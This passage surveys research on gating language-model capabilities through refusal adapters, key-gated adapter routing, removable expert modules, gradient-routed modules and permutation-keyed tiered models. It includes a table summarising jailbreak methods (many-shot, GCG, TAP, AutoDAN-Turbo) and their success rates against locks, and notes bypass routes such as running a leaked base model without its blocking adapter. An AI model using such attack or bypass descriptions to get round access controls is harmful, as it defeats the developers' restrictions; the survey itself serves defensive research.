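He, Duddu and Asokan solve this with a cap on the spectral norm of the merged correction, which is the most that a matrix can stretch any vector. In each layer, the cap depends on the strongest single adapter:

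cap = τ × maxᵢ ‖ΔWᵢ‖

ΔWᵢ is the correction from adapter i, and τ is a number up to 1 that the developer chooses. If the merged correction exceeds the cap, the server scales all its weights by the same factor to meet the cap. For example, adapters with norms of 2.0 and 1.5 might have a combined norm of 3.0. With τ = 0.8 the cap is 1.6, so the scaling factor is 1.6/3.0, or about 0.53. In tests on a DeepSeek mathematics model, seven of eight standard merging methods made the model refuse nearly everything, and the eighth left the locked features partly open.

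The main tests covered mathematics, database queries, summarising, and general knowledge (MMLU). The locked features scored zero in every combination, and the unlocked features lost at most seven percentage points. The largest losses were between mathematics and MMLU, which includes mathematics questions.

The method became less precise when the researchers replaced general knowledge with five of its subjects, such as law and history, for a total of eight features. With every feature except philosophy locked, the model still answered 6% to 11% of questions correctly in the other four subjects, and its philosophy score fell from 49% to 34%.

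Adding a feature requires only one new adapter, but the developer must tune τ for each combination. He, Duddu and Asokan tuned it on 100 examples from each test set, so their results may slightly overstate how well the method works.

### How well the refusals hold up

The researchers compared their adapters with a password lock based on Greenblatt and colleagues' recipe, which they changed so that the model refuses instead of giving a weak answer. This table shows how often four kinds of attack got past the lock on mathematics in DeepSeek-7B-Math.

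| Attack | Method | Password lock | He, Duddu and Asokan's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many-shot | Fills the prompt with solved examples | 57% | 0% |
| GCG | Searches for a string that makes the model start a helpful answer | 87% | 1% |
| TAP | Has a second language model write prompts and refine the best ones | 91% | 2% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Has an AI agent build up a collection of jailbreak strategies | 95% | 5% |

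The adapter is much harder to get past than the password lock, and no attack on it succeeded more than 5% of the time on any of the three models tested. However, an attack counted as successful if the response lacked words such as "sorry" or "unable", whether or not the mathematics was right. Also, only the adapter had adversarial training, so a password lock with the same training might resist these attacks far better.

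The researchers tried adding circuit breaking to the password lock, which made it more robust. The combined lock worked when they locked only mathematics but failed when they also locked database queries. The model then solved 38% of the mathematics problems, close to the original model's 40%. Adapters seem to handle several features better, because the developer trains each adapter separately and never changes the base model.

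These attacks all assume that the attacker can only send prompts. If the base model leaks, a blocking adapter offers no protection, because the thief can run the model without it and use every capability. Merging the adapter into the weights before releasing them would not help much, because an attacker could still try to remove the refusal by fine-tuning.

Withholding an unlocking adapter protects its contents only if the base model doesn't already have them. Private records easily meet that condition, so someone who steals the hospital's base model but not its cardiology adapter can't extract the cardiology records with any prompt. To restrict virology this way, a developer would first have to filter it out of the pretraining data and then fit the whole capability into the adapter, which may be too small to hold it. A blocking adapter has the practical advantage that a developer can add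 it to an existing model without repeating pretraining.

If the server fails to attach an unlocking adapter, a doctor can't get at the records and will probably complain. Failing to attach a blocking adapter gives the customer a feature for free, which the customer may not report.

### Choosing an adapter with a key

*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026) combines separate adapters with a key in the prompt. The system is also called LOCKET, but it works quite differently from He, Duddu and Asokan's. It has a revealing adapter, trained on an organisation's original documents, and a defended adapter, which in the basic version is trained on copies of those documents in which software has masked names and other personal details. A small neural network called the gate sends requests with the correct key to the revealing adapter and should send all others to the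 defended one.

The key is a string of 20 letters and digits, which the organisation's private tokenizer turns into a single token. It must come first in the prompt. In the models that Shaaban and Elmahallawy use, a token's internal state depends only on that token and the ones before it. The gate reads the state at the key's position, so nothing the user writes after the key can change the gate's output. The server then removes the key and generates the answer with the chosen adapter.

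This avoids a weakness of the SUDO key, whose effect on the model can depend on the rest of the prompt. The gate is still a trained network, so it could in principle respond to another token as if it were the key. Shaaban and Elmahallawy tested each of the 128,259 tokens in a Llama model's vocabulary in the key's position, and only the key activated the revealing adapter. The gate was also correct on all 3,922 prompts in a separate test that included jailbreaks and misplaced keys.

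In another test, an attacker saw a passage from a European Court of Human Rights case with a person's name missing and chose, from 50 candidates, the name to which the model assigned the highest probability. With the correct key, the attacker was right 53% of the time on Qwen3-8B and 66% on Gemma-2-2B. Without it, the success rates were 7.5% and 6.3%. A random guess would be right 2% of the time, so the defended model probably still leaked some information, though some clues may have come from the passage itself.

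Shaaban and Elmahallawy also trained revealing adapters on three document collections and gave each its own key. For names in emails from the energy company Enron, the attack succeeded 41% of the time with the Enron key and 6% without a key. With the keys for the other two collections, it succeeded 8% and 4% of the time. These keys separated subjects much better than the rebuilt SudoLM, where permission for the wrong subject unlocked answers to most of the restricted questions. A key for court cases selects an adapter that was not trained on the emails, so the adapter adds no information about them.

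The defended adapter's safety depends on how it was trained. In a membership inference test on the court cases, where 0.5 again means guessing, the revealing adapter scored 0.69 and the one trained on masked documents still scored 0.63, so masking the personal details did little to hide which cases were in the training data. Training with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit the influence of any one record, lowered the score to 0.50.

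If a key leaks, the organisation can replace it by retraining the gate, without changing the base model or the adapters. But the key restricts access only while the adapters stay on the server, because someone who copies the revealing adapter can attach it directly to the base model and bypass the gate. The organisation therefore has to guard the adapter file as carefully as the documents it was trained on.

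## Expert modules that can be left out

An adapter may be too small for a capability such as advanced virology, so several research groups have tried putting restricted material into larger expert modules. Some of these designs keep the restricted data away from the shared weights entirely, while others let a little of it reach those weights to get a better model.

### One expert for each security domain

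A company might train a code-completion model on its repositories, but not every engineer is allowed to read every repository. A model trained on all of them may reveal code to engineers who lack access to it, while one trained only on code that everyone can read will be worse. *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) divides the data into security domains, such as individual repositories, and lets each domain influence only one expert.

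They borrow their standard from computer security, where it is called non-interference. Data that a user may not read must have no effect at all on what that user gets:

M_D(a, x) = M_D′(a, x) whenever dⱼ = d′ⱼ for every domain j in a

D and D′ are two versions of the training data, a is the set of domains the user may read, x is the prompt, and M gives the probability of every possible output. If the company replaced all the code of a secret project with something else and retrained the model, an engineer without access to that project would get exactly the same probabilities as before.

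A system can fail this standard even with the forbidden experts switched off, because the choice among the permitted ones can also leak information. AdapterSwap's router would fail because it learns from sample texts from every group, so changing a forbidden group's texts could change which permitted adapter ranks first.

Tiwari and colleagues choose experts using only the permitted domains. The server turns the start of the user's text into an embedding, compares it with a stored embedding for each permitted domain, and runs the three experts whose domains match best. It then averages their predictions, giving more weight to experts that better predicted the text up to that point. If three experts gave that text probabilities in the ratio 6:3:1, their next predictions would get weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A faster version first sorts all the domains, including forbidden ones, into clusters,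 so it does not seem to meet the definition fully.

The experts in these tests were small adapters with 14.1 million parameters each, which did almost as well as fine-tuning all 117 million parameters of GPT-2 for each domain. The researchers trained one adapter on each of 50 Reddit communities. Perplexity fell by 11.5% on average for users with access to one community and by about 38% for users with access to all 50. Ordinary fine-tuning on all the data, with no access control, lowered perplexity by 48%. By default, the server used 10,000 tokens of the user's text to choose the experts, far more than most prompts contain.

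Non-interference protects data but doesn't necessarily restrict a capability. In tests on users who could not access the community a text came from but could access enough others, the largest improvement was only about 8% lower, and only about 4% lower for Python code. The other experts had learned most of what the missing one had. A company can still keep a project's source code confidential this way, but a developer restricting virology would have to put everything a model could learn virology from behind the same permission.

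### Experts trained by separate data owners

*FLEXOLMO* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) lets several organisations build one model without sharing their data with each other. Each owner starts with the same public 7-billion-parameter model and makes two copies of its feed-forward blocks. The owner freezes one copy, along with the attention layers, and trains the other on its own data. Every owner's expert learns to work with the same frozen weights, so experts trained separately can be combined afterwards.

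The combined model also needs a router. Each layer computes:

y = Σ softmax(r(x))ᵢ Mᵢ(x), with r(x) = Wx

Here x is the token's hidden state, Mᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and the sum covers the k experts with the highest scores. Each row of the matrix W is one expert's router embedding, and multiplying W by x gives each expert a score. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If a model had only two experts, a mathematics expert with a score of 2 and the public expert with a score of 1, their weights would be 0.73 and 0.27.

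Training W normally requires all the data in one place. In FlexOlmo, each owner trains only its own row of W. The row starts as the average embedding of 1,000 of the owner's documents. The owner then adjusts it while training the expert, keeping the public expert's row frozen. To combine the experts, the developer stacks the rows into one matrix.

Each row was trained against only the public row, so two owners' experts might both score highly for a token that suits just one of them. Subtracting a little from every owner's score reduces this problem, because an expert must then beat the public one by a margin. In a test with four experts and no final router tuning, leaving out this adjustment lowered the average score from 46.7 to 45.8. Training the experts without the frozen copy lowered the average to 38.8 and the mathematics score from 51.5 to 19.3.

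To withdraw an owner's data, the developer deletes that owner's expert and router row. No remaining weight was trained on the data, so its influence is gone and nobody has to test whether the model has forgotten it. This guarantee is weaker if the developer takes an optional last step, which tunes the whole router on public documents that resemble each owner's data. A classifier trained on the private data picks these documents, so the private data slightly influences the other owners' rows. Skipping the optional step lowers the largest model's average score from 52.4 to 51.3.

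That model combines the public expert with seven others, for news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit. It has 37 billion parameters, 20 billion of them active for each token. Shi and colleagues tested it on 31 tasks and report an average relative gain of 41% over the public model. However, the average scores they list rise from 42.4 to 52.4, a gain of about 24%. Most of the improvement came in subjects where the public model was weak. Mathematics scores rose from 8.2 to 48.5, and programming scores from 1.1 to 17.2.

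FlexOlmo lost fairly little performance by keeping the data apart. In the four-expert test, it scored 47.8 with router tuning. An ordinary mixture-of-experts model trained on the pooled data scored 46.3 with the same computation and 51.5 with twice as much.

The researchers also removed the news expert, and the model became worse at writing news but stayed about as good at unrelated tasks. This is a weak test of restriction, because the public model already scored 76.0 on news writing and the complete model only 80.7. Removing the mathematics expert would have shown more clearly how much capability a developer can withhold.

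An owner who contributes an expert also needs to know whether other people can extract the training text from it. Shi and colleagues prompted the model with the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 documents from the mathematics data and generated ten continuations per document. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original. The table shows the extraction rates.

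| Model | Documents extracted |
|---|---|
| Public model, never trained on the mathematics data | 0.1% |
| Separate model trained on the mathematics data | 1.6% |
| FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert | 0.7% |
| Model deliberately overfitted to a small dataset, to check the attack | 60% |

A rate of 0.7% may be acceptable for mathematics pages, but for patient records it would mean exposing 7 patients in every 1,000. The researchers recommend that owners of sensitive data train their experts with differential privacy.

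### How GRAM trains its modules

Tiwari and Shi's groups both add experts to a model that has already finished pretraining on public data. Roland and colleagues' method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), trains the restricted modules and the general model together from the start. Each layer has a large core feed-forward block and, beside it, a much smaller module for each restricted subject:

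h_out = Σ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in)

The layer receives h_in and produces h_out. E₁ is the core block, and its switch m₁ is always 1. Each other switch is 1 if the user may access that module's subject and 0 otherwise. For a user who may access only virology, the layer adds the outputs of the core block and the virology module. GRAM has no router that chooses experts token by token.

The hard part is getting knowledge of virology to collect in the virology module. Training computes a gradient for each weight, which gives the direction and size of the change that would lower the loss. It does this by working backwards through the network from the loss. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes a way to block or weaken this backward signal depending on the data:

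g(v) = Σ α(v,u) g(u) ∂u/∂v

Here v is a value computed inside the network, the sum covers the later values u that depend directly on it, and g is the gradient signal. Ordinary training sets every α to 1. If the developer sets α to 0 on some path for virology text, that text can't change earlier weights through that path. This affects only learning, so the model's predictions for the text stay the same.

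GRAM applies this idea to whole modules. Every batch of training text has a label, which determines what runs and what learns:

| Batch | Parts that run | Parts that training updates |
|---|---|---|
| General text | The core, plus one random module with probability p_cr | Every part that ran |
| Virology text | The core and the virology module | The virology module always; the core with probability p_as |

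The core here includes the attention layers and everything else that all users share, as well as the core feed-forward blocks.

The auxiliary spread, p_as, controls how much the core learns from restricted text. When Roland and colleagues raised it from 0 to 1 on the children's stories, the compute ratio rose from 0.90 to 0.97 on general stories and from 0.88 to 1.04 on permitted topics. But the ratio on withheld topics also rose, from 0.69 to 0.89, because more of what the model learned about them ended up in the core. A developer therefore has to trade separation against model quality.

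The core robustness parameter, p_cr, prepares the model for modules being switched on and off. With p_cr at 0, the model scored 0.98 on general stories with every module off but only 0.87 with one on, because the modules had never been trained on general text and interfered with it. For values between 0.4 and 0.8, both scores were about 0.93. With p_cr at 1, a module was always running during training, so the core came to depend on it and the score with the modules off fell to 0.79. The researchers recommend values of 0.3 to 0.5 for p_as and 0.2 to 0.5 for p_cr.

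At a p_as of 0.5, about half of the virology batches change the shared weights. GRAM therefore doesn't satisfy non-interference, and removing a module doesn't guarantee that its data no longer influences the model. Even at a p_as of 0, restricted data could affect the core indirectly, because a module sometimes runs while the core is learning from general text. GRAM is therefore a poor choice for patient records, where one memorised fact can do harm. It may still be suitable for restricting a capability, if measurements show that little enough of the capability remains once the module is removed.

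### Results on stories and dual-use subjects

On the children's stories, one GRAM model closely matched the five separately filtered models. Its compute ratio averaged 0.95 on permitted topics and 0.77 on withheld ones, compared with 0.96 and 0.78 for filtering. One prompt began with a boy named Samuel waking before dawn to a strange whirring sound. The model continued the story with a small, glowing alien in the yard when the alien module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

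The shared core seems essential. DEMix, an earlier design, gives every subject an expert of the same size and has no core block. It scored only 0.25 on general stories and 0.18 on permitted topics. Each expert had to learn basic language separately, and those for the restricted topics had little text to learn it from. GRAM also worked with more modules. With 20 restricted topics instead of four, it still scored about 0.9 on permitted topics and no more than 0.74 on withheld ones.

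For a more realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on about 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, program code and general scientific papers. They added 40 million tokens for each of four restricted subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Lisp stood in for a company's private code because it is rarer than the languages in the general data. Every model learned the format of academic writing from the general scientific papers, so a low score on virology papers would reflect missing knowledge of virology rather than unfamiliar formatting.

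The researchers compared GRAM with filtering and with LoRA adapters that each unlocked one subject. They trained the adapters on top of a frozen base model that had been trained only on the general text. Each adapter had about 49 million parameters, the same as one GRAM module.

On general text, permitted subjects and withheld subjects, GRAM and LoRA both came close to filtering, and needed a fifth of its training compute. With the relevant module or adapter switched on, the compute ratio for virology was about 0.98 for GRAM and 0.95 for LoRA. The adapters therefore had enough capacity here, but the experiment favoured them because there was little restricted text and the models trained on it only briefly.

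Removing the virology module caused a quite specific loss of knowledge. Roland and colleagues measured how well the model predicted each word in a sentence about the herpes virus HSV-1. Without the module, the model became worse at predicting words such as "latency" and "viral", but hardly any worse at ordinary words. A developer can also give partial access by multiplying a module's output by a number between 0 and 1. As this number rose, the model got steadily better at the restricted subject, and its performance on general text did not change.

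### Several permissions and missing labels

Roland and colleagues tested whether GRAM's modules combine better than LoRA adapters by comparing models with only virology switched on to models with all four subjects on. GRAM's virology score stayed high in both cases, but the LoRA models got worse on every kind of text when all four adapters were active. All four GRAM modules had never run together during training, and the researchers don't know why GRAM handles combinations better. If the result holds for every combination, one training run gives a developer all 16 sets of permissions.

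The training method may matter more than the kind of module. In models with 100 million parameters, the researchers built GRAM's modules as LoRA adapters, and also added small feed-forward modules after pretraining, as they had previously done with LoRA adapters. Models trained the same way got similar scores with either kind of module.

GRAM also handles unlabelled restricted text better than filtering and LoRA do. To test this, Roland and colleagues removed half the labels and trained 400-million-parameter models. Filtering and LoRA had to treat the unlabelled text as general, so their shared weights learned virology from it. GRAM ran and updated the core and every module on unlabelled batches.

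| Method, with half the labels missing | Compute ratio on withheld subjects | Compute ratio on general text |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Filtering | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.85 | not stated |

Roland and colleagues attribute GRAM's advantage to an effect called absorption. Training on labelled virology papers first makes the virology module good at predicting virology text. When the model later trains on an unlabelled virology paper, that module already contributes much of the prediction, so most of the new learning also goes into it and the core has less left to learn. They have not tested this explanation directly.

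This is GRAM's clearest advantage over filtering, but the evidence is limited. The researchers had to change the sizes of the core and the modules to get good results. They tested the models only with every module off, so the scores don't show how well the models would serve authorised users. The unlabelled half also came from the same sources as the labelled half. On the real web, the virology text that developers miss may look different from the text they find, and the modules might absorb less of it.

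### Larger models and untested conditions

Roland and colleagues repeated the main comparison at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with virology permitted and the other three subjects withheld. Filtering withheld more as the models grew, and GRAM and LoRA closely matched it at every size. The researchers suggest that larger models learn more subject-specific knowledge, so leaving out the restricted text makes a bigger difference.

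GRAM's virology score at 5 billion parameters was above the trend, probably because of a change in training. Large training runs process a batch in pieces and add up the gradients. In the smaller GRAM models, the way this was done seems to have diluted the modules' updates with gradients from general text. The researchers compensated by training the models on restricted text three or four times as often. For the largest model, they corrected the method but kept the extra restricted text. In a check at 200 million parameters, the correction alone raised the score on permitted subjects from 0.75 to 1.11 and left withheld subjects almost unchanged. The researchers believe the right settings would bring the largest model back in line with filtering, but this is an estimate. They also trained only one model per method at each of the two largest sizes.

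The results may not carry over to finished chatbots, because none of the models went through instruction tuning or the other training that follows pretraining, which could strengthen or weaken the separation. All the main results are also measurements of loss. A model that predicts virology papers poorly is probably worse at virology, but no one tested the models on tasks such as planning an experiment or finding a software flaw. If a helpful and a harmful capability rely on the same knowledge, separating them may be impossible with any method.

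### Experts that specialise without labels

GRAM still needs labels for at least some of its data. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) tried to make experts specialise by subject without labels. In ordinary mixture-of-experts models, experts tend to specialise in things like prepositions or punctuation, so a single document uses most of them. Wang and colleagues reasoned that the tokens in one document usually concern the same subject, so they made each document's tokens share a limited pool of experts.

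Wang and colleagues' model has 128 experts in each layer, one of which is always active, and uses 8 for each token. During training, the router averages its probabilities over a whole document and makes the experts with the highest averages that document's pool. It then chooses each token's experts from this pool. The pool's size varies randomly between documents so that the model learns to work with many different numbers of experts. To keep the router from relying on only a few experts overall, training balances expert use over a much larger set of documents than usual. Balancing it over a few documents at a time would push the router to spread each document's tokens across many experts.

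After training on a trillion tokens, the experts had grouped themselves by subjects such as health, news reporting and US politics. For each subject in a set of tests, the researchers kept the most relevant experts and deleted the rest:

| Experts kept | Drop in accuracy, EMO | Drop in accuracy, ordinary mixture-of-experts model |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 1 point | about 10 points |
| 12.5% | about 3 points | about 15 points |

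Grouping the experts left the complete EMO model about as good as an ordinary one. The grouping is useful for running a model on a computer with limited memory, but it isn't reliable enough for access control. The tests show that the health experts are sufficient for health questions, but a developer who wants to restrict health knowledge needs to know that the model fails without them. The remaining experts might answer many of the questions, as the other Reddit communities' experts did in Tiwari and colleagues' tests. The always-active expert and the attention layers also learn from every document, and the early layers show little division by subject. The developer also can't choose the boundaries between groups in advance. Wang and colleagues mention withholding biomedical experts from some users only as a possible future use.

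*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) does test removal. It describes a way to move hazardous knowledge into deletable experts in an existing mixture-of-experts model, without repeating pretraining. With the open-weight model Qwen3.5, deleting these experts lowered the score on WMDP's biology questions from 80.8% to 32.4%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The score on MMLU fell only from 80.1% to 77.2%. At an earlier stage of the process, deleting the experts had lowered the biology score only to 62.9%.

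## Permutation keys over a single set of weights

El Feghali and colleagues described Tiered Language Models (TLMs) in June 2026. A developer can publish every weight of a TLM and withhold only a permutation key, the list of blocks to swap. A developer who instead restricts a subject by withholding an expert module never gives the public the complete model.

### How a swap changes the output

A feed-forward block contains many neurons. Each neuron reads the hidden state through its input weights, then uses its output weights to add something back to the hidden state. In a toy network where the hidden state is a single number h, each neuron could add:

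output weight × max(0, input weight × h)

The toy network has two layers with two neurons each:

| Neuron | Layer | Input weight | Output weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 2 | 1 | −1 |

Suppose h starts at 1. In layer 1, A adds 2 and B adds 1, which makes h = 4. In layer 2, C adds 12 and D subtracts 4, so the output is 12.

If we swap B and C, A still adds 2 in layer 1 but C adds 3, which makes h = 6. In layer 2, B adds 6 and D subtracts 6, so the output is 6. The swap keeps the same eight weights but changes what the network computes.

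Neurons A and B have to come from different layers. Swapping them within the same layer would change nothing, because the layer sums its neurons' contributions and the order of a sum doesn't matter. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) gives the general argument for feed-forward layers, and *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) shows that the same is true of attention heads, which work in parallel within an attention block.

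### TrojanNet, the ancestor

The closest earlier work hid one image classifier inside another. Guo, Wu and Weinberger (2020), in *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks*, called their method TrojanNet. They shuffled the individual weights in each layer, which breaks up the neurons and so does change what the layer computes. A password determines the shuffle. They trained both arrangements at once by adding their losses:

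L(w) = L_public(w) + L_secret(π(w))

Here w is the list of weights in the public arrangement, and π(w) is the same list shuffled into the secret arrangement. Each weight receives one gradient from each arrangement, and training updates the weight using their sum.

ResNet50, a standard network, learned four image-recognition tasks, each with a different arrangement of the same weights, and was almost as accurate as a separate network for each task. The largest drop was on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, from 94.5% to 93.8%. However, this version stored extra numbers for each task, which could reveal that the file held more than one task. A version without them lost about 3 percentage points on CIFAR-10.

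TrojanNet was designed to conceal a model rather than to control access to it. Guo and colleagues imagined an industrial spy who smuggles a company's private model out inside a harmless-looking public one, so the file must not reveal that a second model exists. They proved that deciding whether any rearrangement of a network's weights performs well on a given task is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Even finding a rearrangement that performs well would be weak evidence of a hidden model. When they rearranged the weights of an ordinary network trained on one set of photographs, CIFAR-100, to match those of a network trained on another, CIFAR-10, as closely as possible, it scored 90.6% on CIFAR-10, although nobody had hidden anything in it.

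A TLM's developer can announce that a keyed version exists and needs to keep only the key secret. TrojanNet's tasks use the same weight values but share no learned features, whereas a TLM leaves about 95% of its weights in place, so both versions can draw on the same grammar and general knowledge.

### Tier parameters and the two configurations

The weights that a key can move are the tier parameters, S. They make up about 5% of the model in the main experiments. The other weights, R, never move. If θ stands for all the weights in their released order, the two configurations are:

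C_pub(θ) = θ

C_K(θ) = θ with the blocks listed in key K swapped

A block is a neuron or an attention head, and it moves with all its input and output weights. Each swap exchanges two blocks of the same kind from different layers. El Feghali and colleagues generated their keys at random. The key for their 180-million-parameter model swaps 2 pairs of heads and 878 pairs of neurons, and the key for their 650-million-parameter model swaps 5 pairs of heads and 2,742 pairs of neurons. The key holds only positions, so it is far smaller than an adapter. Applying the same key again returns every block to its original position.

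### Why a finished model cannot be converted

Picking a key for an existing model would take much less compute. El Feghali and colleagues tried random swaps on Qwen-3-8B, an open-weight model with about 8 billion parameters. Swaps covering 5% of the weights cut its MMLU score from 74.7% to 50.8%. Guessing scores 25%, so the model lost almost half of its lead over guessing. Training fits each layer to the signals from the layers before it, so a neuron moved to the wrong layer receives signals it was not trained to process.

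A developer could publish the scrambled model and use the key to restore the original, but the swaps do general damage, so the public model would be worse at everything. The aim is a public model that lacks one capability and is otherwise good.

Fine-tuning only partly repairs the damage a key does to an ordinary model. The researchers applied a key to such a model with 180 million parameters and fine-tuned it on Spanish. Its loss on English text started above 5.0 (a perplexity of about 150), while the keyed configuration of a TLM of the same size had a loss of about 3.13 after pretraining (a perplexity of about 23). The ordinary model improved during fine-tuning but never caught up, so the developer has to choose the key before pretraining and train both configurations from the start.

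### Joint pretraining

During pretraining, both configurations learn from the same public text. At each step, the training program runs the text through the public configuration, makes the swaps, and runs it through the keyed configuration. This gives two losses, ℓ_pub and ℓ_K. The program then computes different gradients for the two groups of weights:

g_S = ∂ℓ_K/∂S

g_R = 0.5 × ∂ℓ_pub/∂R + 0.5 × ∂ℓ_K/∂R

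Training updates the weights that never move using the public and keyed configurations equally, but it updates the tier parameters using only the keyed configuration, even though the public configuration also uses them.

Suppose the public gradient for some weight is −0.4 and the keyed gradient is +0.2. Training moves a weight in the opposite direction to its gradient. If the weight belongs to R, training uses the average, −0.1, so the weight goes up a little, which helps the public configuration more than it hurts the keyed one. If the weight is a tier parameter, training uses only the keyed gradient, so the weight goes down and the public configuration gets slightly worse.

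Only changes to R can lower the public loss again. Over many steps, the public configuration comes to depend mostly on the weights in R and to work despite whatever the tier parameters contribute. This prepares it for the next stage, when the tier parameters change again.

At the end of pretraining, the key gives a second general model of about the same quality as the public one, with no special capabilities. When the researchers gave the smaller TLM the start of a tomato sauce recipe and asked for a deeper flavour, the public configuration added lemon juice and the keyed one added tomato paste and olive oil.

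### Private fine-tuning

Next, the developer freezes R and trains only the tier parameters on the restricted data, using the keyed configuration. The tier parameters are still part of the public model, so changing them could damage it or pass on some of the restricted knowledge. The loss therefore has a second part:

L(S) = ℓ_K(private text) + β × KL(p₀ ‖ p)

KL(p₀ ‖ p) = Σ p₀ log(p₀/p)

Here p₀ is the public configuration's probability for each possible next token before fine-tuning, and p is its current probability. The KL divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The program measures it on public text, and β is 0.1 in the main experiments.

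For example, suppose the public model originally gave two possible tokens a probability of 0.5 each. If fine-tuning shifts these to 0.4 and 0.6, the divergence is about 0.02. If it shifts them to 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is about 0.51, so a shift four times as large is penalized about 25 times as much.

In the toy network, the keyed output can change while the public output stays the same. Suppose B and C are the tier parameters and the developer wants a higher keyed output. Raising B's output weight from 1 to 3 increases the keyed output from 6 to 18, but also increases the public output from 12 to 18. Also lowering C's input weight from 3 to 2 returns the public output to 12 and leaves the keyed output at 15. A real model has millions of tier parameters, and training is a search for combinations of changes that cancel out in one arrangement but not in the other.

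With a smaller β, the keyed configuration learned Spanish better but the public configuration drifted further. More tier parameters also improved the keyed configuration's Spanish, although during pretraining the larger keys gave slightly worse results in both configurations.

To compute p₀, the program must keep a frozen copy of the model in memory. El Feghali and colleagues also tried replacing the KL penalty with ordinary training on public text in both configurations. With one key, this taught the keyed configuration more Spanish but preserved the public model slightly less well. With several keys, it was less reliable at preserving what earlier tiers had learned.

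### A language, instructions and 400 biographies

The researchers pretrained both TLMs on FineWeb, a collection of English web pages, using about 100 tokens per parameter, or 18 billion tokens for the 180-million-parameter model and 65 billion for the 650-million-parameter one. They then added three kinds of private material to see whether any of it reached the public configuration.

In the first test, the larger model was fine-tuned on 4 billion tokens of Spanish. The keyed configuration got steadily better at predicting Spanish and no worse at English, while the public configuration did not improve at Spanish and stayed the same at English. A run with Portuguese gave similar results. The separation is more convincing because the KL penalty covered only English text, so the loss never directly penalized the public configuration for learning Spanish.

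Given "La capital de España es", the public configuration repeated fragments of the prompt. The keyed configuration completed the sentence in correct Spanish, describing the capital as one of the cities in the province of Madrid. It had clearly learned the language, but its completion didn't name the capital.

The second test used Alpaca, a dataset of instructions with suitable responses. A larger language model, gpt-oss-120b, judged the answers on the AlpacaEval benchmark. The keyed configuration's win rate rose from about 50% to more than 85% within 500 training steps, while the public configuration's fell to about 15%.

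These win rates are hard to interpret because the paper does not name the opponent. The keyed configuration began near 50%, and the two final figures add up to about 100%, so the judge probably compared the two configurations with each other. If so, the public configuration's win rate fell because the keyed one improved, which fits the public model's nearly constant loss on English text. The 85% would then show only that the keyed configuration beat a small model with no instruction training. When asked to describe the winning play of a championship game, the public configuration kept repeating that the pass was a touchdown pass, while the keyed one wrote a short, coherent description.

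The biographies are the closest of the three to a hospital's confidential records. The researchers invented 400 people and gave each an age, a profession, a hobby and a salary. Each biography states these facts in four sentences, and the training data contains every biography in all 24 sentence orders, or 9,600 texts in total. They fine-tuned the smaller TLM for about 27 passes over these texts. They then gave the model three of a person's sentences and the beginning of the fourth, and checked whether it completed the missing fact exactly. The keyed configuration learned every fact, while the public configuration scored zero throughout.

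A zero on this test rules out the most obvious kind of leak, but the public configuration could still assign the correct salary a slightly higher probability than a wrong one without ever outputting it. The test that Shaaban and Elmahallawy used on their adapters, in which an attacker picks the most likely name from 50 candidates, could detect such a difference. The biographies also need little of the model's capacity, since they contain 1,600 facts and the smaller model has about 9 million tier parameters.

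### Several keys in order of rank

A TLM can have more than two tiers. The developer chooses several keys, each of which moves a different group of tier parameters. The tiers are cumulative, so a user at tier 2 applies keys 1 and 2, and a user at tier 3 applies keys 1, 2 and 3. Each user gets the capabilities of their own tier and every tier below it.

During pretraining, the program trains the public configuration at every step and takes turns with the keyed ones. It then fine-tunes the tiers one after another, starting with the lowest. When it reaches tier i, it changes only that tier's parameters, and the loss has three parts:

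L(Sᵢ) = ℓᵢ(private text i) + β Σ KL on public text, for every configuration + β′ Σ KL on private text j, for every tier j below i

The second part keeps every configuration's behavior on public text from changing. The third keeps the new tier from damaging what the lower tiers have learned, by comparing each lower tier with a copy saved when that tier finished training.

El Feghali and colleagues built a three-tier model with 180 million parameters, using three keys that each covered 5% of the weights. They taught the tiers German, Turkish and Spanish in turn, with 2 billion tokens of each. Every tier learned its language and kept it while later tiers trained. The loss on English changed by less than 0.005 throughout.

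The extra checks made fine-tuning much slower. Training on the three languages took about 27.5 hours on eight processors, compared with 2.5 hours for Spanish alone in a two-tier model, though there was only three times as much text. The public part of the loss includes every configuration, so each additional tier adds work to every step.

A ladder of keys, where each level includes everything below it, suits security clearances better than it suits a hospital, where a cardiologist should not automatically see what the finance office sees. Four keys in a ladder give only five levels of access, while four independent permissions give 16 combinations. The keys move separate groups of weights, so a user could apply key 3 without keys 1 and 2, but the model is never trained with that arrangement and it may not work well.

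### What the training costs

Running every batch through both configurations roughly doubles the compute needed for pretraining. The main experiments used this method, and training the larger model took about three and a half days on eight Nvidia H100 processors.

The keyed configuration doesn't have to run at every step. If it runs once every f steps, it adds about 100/f percent more computation. The researchers trained several 180-million-parameter models with different values of f. The public configuration performed equally well in all of them. The keyed configuration performed best when it ran at every step, but running it every 20 steps came close with only about 5% more computation. After fine-tuning on Spanish, the differences between these models almost disappeared.

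The public configuration also learns more slowly than an ordinary model because it can't adjust its tier parameters. It needed about 6% more training steps to reach the same loss on English. The two overheads multiply, so a developer who used f = 20 would need about 1.05 × 1.06 = 1.11 times the computation to match an ordinary model. For the largest models, the extra 11% costs a lot of money, but much less than training a second model from scratch.

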